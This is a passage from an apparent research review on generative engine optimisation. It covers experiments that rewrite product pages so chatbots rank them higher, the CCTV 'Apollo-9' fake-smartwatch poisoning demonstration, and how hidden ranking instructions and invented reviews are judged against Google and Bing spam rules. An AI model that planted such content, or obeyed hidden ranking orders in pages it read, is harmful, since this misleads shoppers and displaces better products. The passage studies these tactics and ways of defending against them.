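These results are less favourable than those of Nimase and colleagues, who found that Content Improvement gained about 0.7 places in a list of ten on GPT-4o-mini. Their requests were simpler, and they averaged out the effect of input order. Both experiments used small models that are now old.

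When Puerto and colleagues also increased the number of products using the same method from one in ten to all ten, the average gain fell steadily towards zero. This is largely because one product can rise in a fixed list only if another falls. A seller who ignores GEO may still lose places to those who adopt it, so all sellers may end up paying for rewrites that leave them roughly where they started.

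### Tests on live chatbots

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of rewritten product pages in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* They invented 80 brands and published six versions of one product page for each, all with the same product specifications. They kept the original description and reviews in one version and rewrote the other five with different GEO methods, including CORE. They then asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini to open the six pages and rank them.

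If the text made no difference, each of the six versions would come first about 17% of the time. The table shows how often CORE's version came first when all six had the same price.

| Chatbot | Links in random order | CORE's link last | CORE's link first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-6) | 82.5% | 73.8% | 93.8% |
| Grok (Expert mode) | 65.0% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Thinking | 82.5% | 23.8% | 28.8% |

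CORE's advantage on ChatGPT was large in every order. The Gemini results are harder to explain, because CORE won less than 30% of the time from either end of the list but 82.5% of the time in random order. Its position alone can hardly account for that higher rate. Kong and colleagues repeated an identical test only on ChatGPT, where the results were stable, so Gemini's answers may have varied between runs.

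The comparison also favoured CORE, because only its texts went through extra rounds of revision based on ChatGPT's live rankings. Three of CORE's designers worked on the study. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly instead of opening the pages, CORE's version had the worst average rank of the six, at 5.56, and the unedited version came first most often. Earlier CORE experiments had found Claude 4 easy to influence, so success on one model may not carry over to its successors.

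Kong and colleagues gave the chatbots the links, so the pages didn't have to compete for a place in the search results. The pages also competed only with other versions of the same product, and no real shoppers took part.

#### An invented smartwatch

A Chinese television demonstration did start with fake content published on the open web. In March 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV had an industry insider promote the "Apollo-9", a smartwatch that didn't exist. China Media Project (2026) reports that the insider published invented specifications and reviews using the Liqing GEO Optimization System, a program bought openly online. A popular chatbot soon recommended the watch, and three days later several did. Caixin Global (2026) reports that there were just over ten fake articles.

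The demonstration shows that false pages can reach live recommendations quickly. It doesn't show how often this works, because it followed one product and had no comparison. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) notes that the programme is a government-backed show meant to expose business practices that harm consumers. The insider planted new articles rather than improving an existing listing.

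Other evidence suggests that such content reaches users. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the CCTV investigation found companies mass-publishing promotional articles to influence AI answers. *AI-Generated Content Embeds Undisclosed Ads and Exposes Personal Data in China* (OECD, 2025) reports that earlier investigations found undisclosed paid promotion in chatbot answers. Outside China, *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that a BBC investigation found misleading pages had influenced Google's AI Overviews and other chatbots.

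None of these cases measures a lasting effect on sales or on what most users see. Martinez found no study up to July 2026 that showed an effect that held across platforms and over time, either on whether AI engines find a page or on what users do afterwards.

### What laboratory attacks take for granted

Most GEO experiments use a fixed list of candidates, as *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out. On a live engine, a page has to get through several stages before it appears in an answer. In a simplified form of Martinez's model,

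*P*(cited) = *P*(engine searches) × *P*(page retrieved) × *P*(cited once retrieved)

Suppose an engine searches the web for 80% of requests, retrieves a particular page in 5% of those searches, and cites the page 20% of the times it retrieves it. The page is then cited in 0.8% of answers. A rewrite that raises the citation rate from 20% to 28% increases this share only to 1.12%. If the rewrite also removes useful search terms and retrieval falls from 5% to 3%, the share drops to 0.67%, lower than before the edit. Martinez reports that rewriting a page to attract citations can make engines less likely to retrieve it.

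Laboratory attackers can also repeat a query as often as their budget allows, and some see numerical scores. GEO services query live engines repeatedly too, so this part of the setup is fairly realistic, but they get noisier feedback and no scores. Martinez describes a 45-day study of four engines that compared the sources cited for the same question on different days. Of all the different sources cited in the two answers, about 34% to 42% appeared in both. For comparison, two answers that cited five sources each and shared three would have an overlap of 43%. The overlap was similar when a question was repeated within a day, so a publisher can't tell whether an edit worked by checking once before it and once after.

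In most experiments, nobody checks the text before the model receives it. Jin and colleagues, who designed CORE, assume that the attacker can change product names, descriptions and reviews. A seller normally writes the names and descriptions but would have to fake customer reviews, which a moderator or filter might remove on a live platform.

Martinez says an answer can also depend on the user's language, location, history and account, whereas Puerto and colleagues assumed that the system knew nothing about the shopper. A live recommender may learn from clicks and purchases, and show a listing less often if shoppers ignore it.

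### Where is the line between optimisation and manipulation?

Jin and colleagues present CORE as a way to help small businesses and independent creators, whose products a chatbot may overlook because a search engine put them near the end of the list. Aggarwal and colleagues' results give this some support. Martinez reports that in their tests, adding citations more than doubled the visibility of the fifth-ranked page and cut that of the first-ranked page by 30%. But large companies can buy the same services, and Puerto and colleagues' results suggest that the advantage shrinks as more competitors adopt them. An invented review is also dishonest even when a small business uses it.

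Li and colleagues, who built GEO Defender, treat the same rewriting methods as attacks when someone uses them maliciously, even if the text contains no false statement or hidden instruction. They cite Martinez for the view that manipulation depends on intent, but Martinez proposes tests that don't require knowing the publisher's intent: whether the text is true, whether it preserves the original meaning, whether it contains hidden instructions, and whether the publisher discloses the promotion.

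The table applies four possible tests to some typical edits.

| Edit | Is it true? | Does it help a reader? | Is its main purpose a higher rank? | Could it displace a better product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding that waterproof boots are waterproof | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Unlikely |
| Changing "sturdy" to "robust" because it ranks higher | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adding an invented review | No | No | Yes | Yes |
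| Adding a hidden order to rank the boots first | Makes no claim | No | Yes | Yes |

**Truthfulness** is the easiest to check if a platform has reliable product data. Kong and colleagues compared the numbers in rewritten descriptions with the products' specifications. Their checker flagged all 80 descriptions written with the method that adds statistics, including an unsupported "18% improvement in heat retention". It flagged only one of CORE's, but it didn't check reviews or claims without numbers. GEO tools can also apply this test before a description is published. The method in *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) instructs its language model not to invent quotations, sources or unverifiable numbers. A true text can still mislead by omission, and a reader may not know that a company paid for it. Wen and colleagues therefore call for disclosure of commercial influence in the answer itself.

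One test for manipulation is whether the text is **useful to a reader**. Hidden instructions and text written only for machines fail it. Changing "sturdy" to "robust" to rank higher also fails, but it doesn't harm readers, so the platform would do better to fix the ranker than to punish the seller.

Intent is hard to judge from a text, and nearly all marketing aims to attract attention. Two sellers could publish the same sentence for different reasons, and a filter would have to treat both sellers alike.

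**Harm to competitors** is too broad a test of manipulation on its own, because an honest improvement also pushes competitors down the ranking. Asking whether the shopper ended up with a worse product is more useful, but it requires an independent judgement of which product was better.

A platform can also reduce the incentive to manipulate rankings. In the shopping experiments in *E-GEO* (2025), adding a clause about questionable content to the ranker's instructions made overt manipulation counterproductive, and the optimiser moved towards ordinary, non-manipulative prose.

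### What search engines allow

Google bases its spam policy mainly on deception and intent. It defines spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems into featuring content prominently, including attempts to manipulate AI responses. Google added the wording about AI on May 15, 2026, and PPC Land (2026) reports that the change clarified existing rules without adding new ones. Google enforces the policy with automated systems and human reviewers, and may lower a site's ranking or remove it from results.

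Several of Google's rules apply to methods described in earlier sections. Google prohibits hidden text meant for search engines, unnatural repetition of keywords, and copying other sites' content with a few synonyms changed. It also bans automated queries that check rankings without permission, so a publisher who ran PRADA's rank checks automatically on Google would break this rule even if every synonym were harmless. Google doesn't list changing a few words on one's own page among its examples, but its general definition could cover it.

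In a guide to its AI search features published in May, Google (2026) also tells site owners that they don't need to rewrite content or create special files for AI systems, and that they should ask whether visitors would find a page satisfying. Google treats separate pages for every variation of a query as spam if their main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI responses. GEO services that write content for long lists of likely questions could break this rule.

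Microsoft revised its Bing guidelines in February 2026 to cover Copilot, its AI assistant, as well as ordinary search, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* (2026). Search Engine Journal reports that Microsoft expanded a brief mention of prompt injection into a full section on AI manipulation, which covers attempts to interfere with the language models behind Bing and Copilot. Microsoft encourages publishers to study how AI systems use their content but prohibits them from interfering with those systems. These rules apply to web search and don't determine what an online marketplace allows in its product listings.
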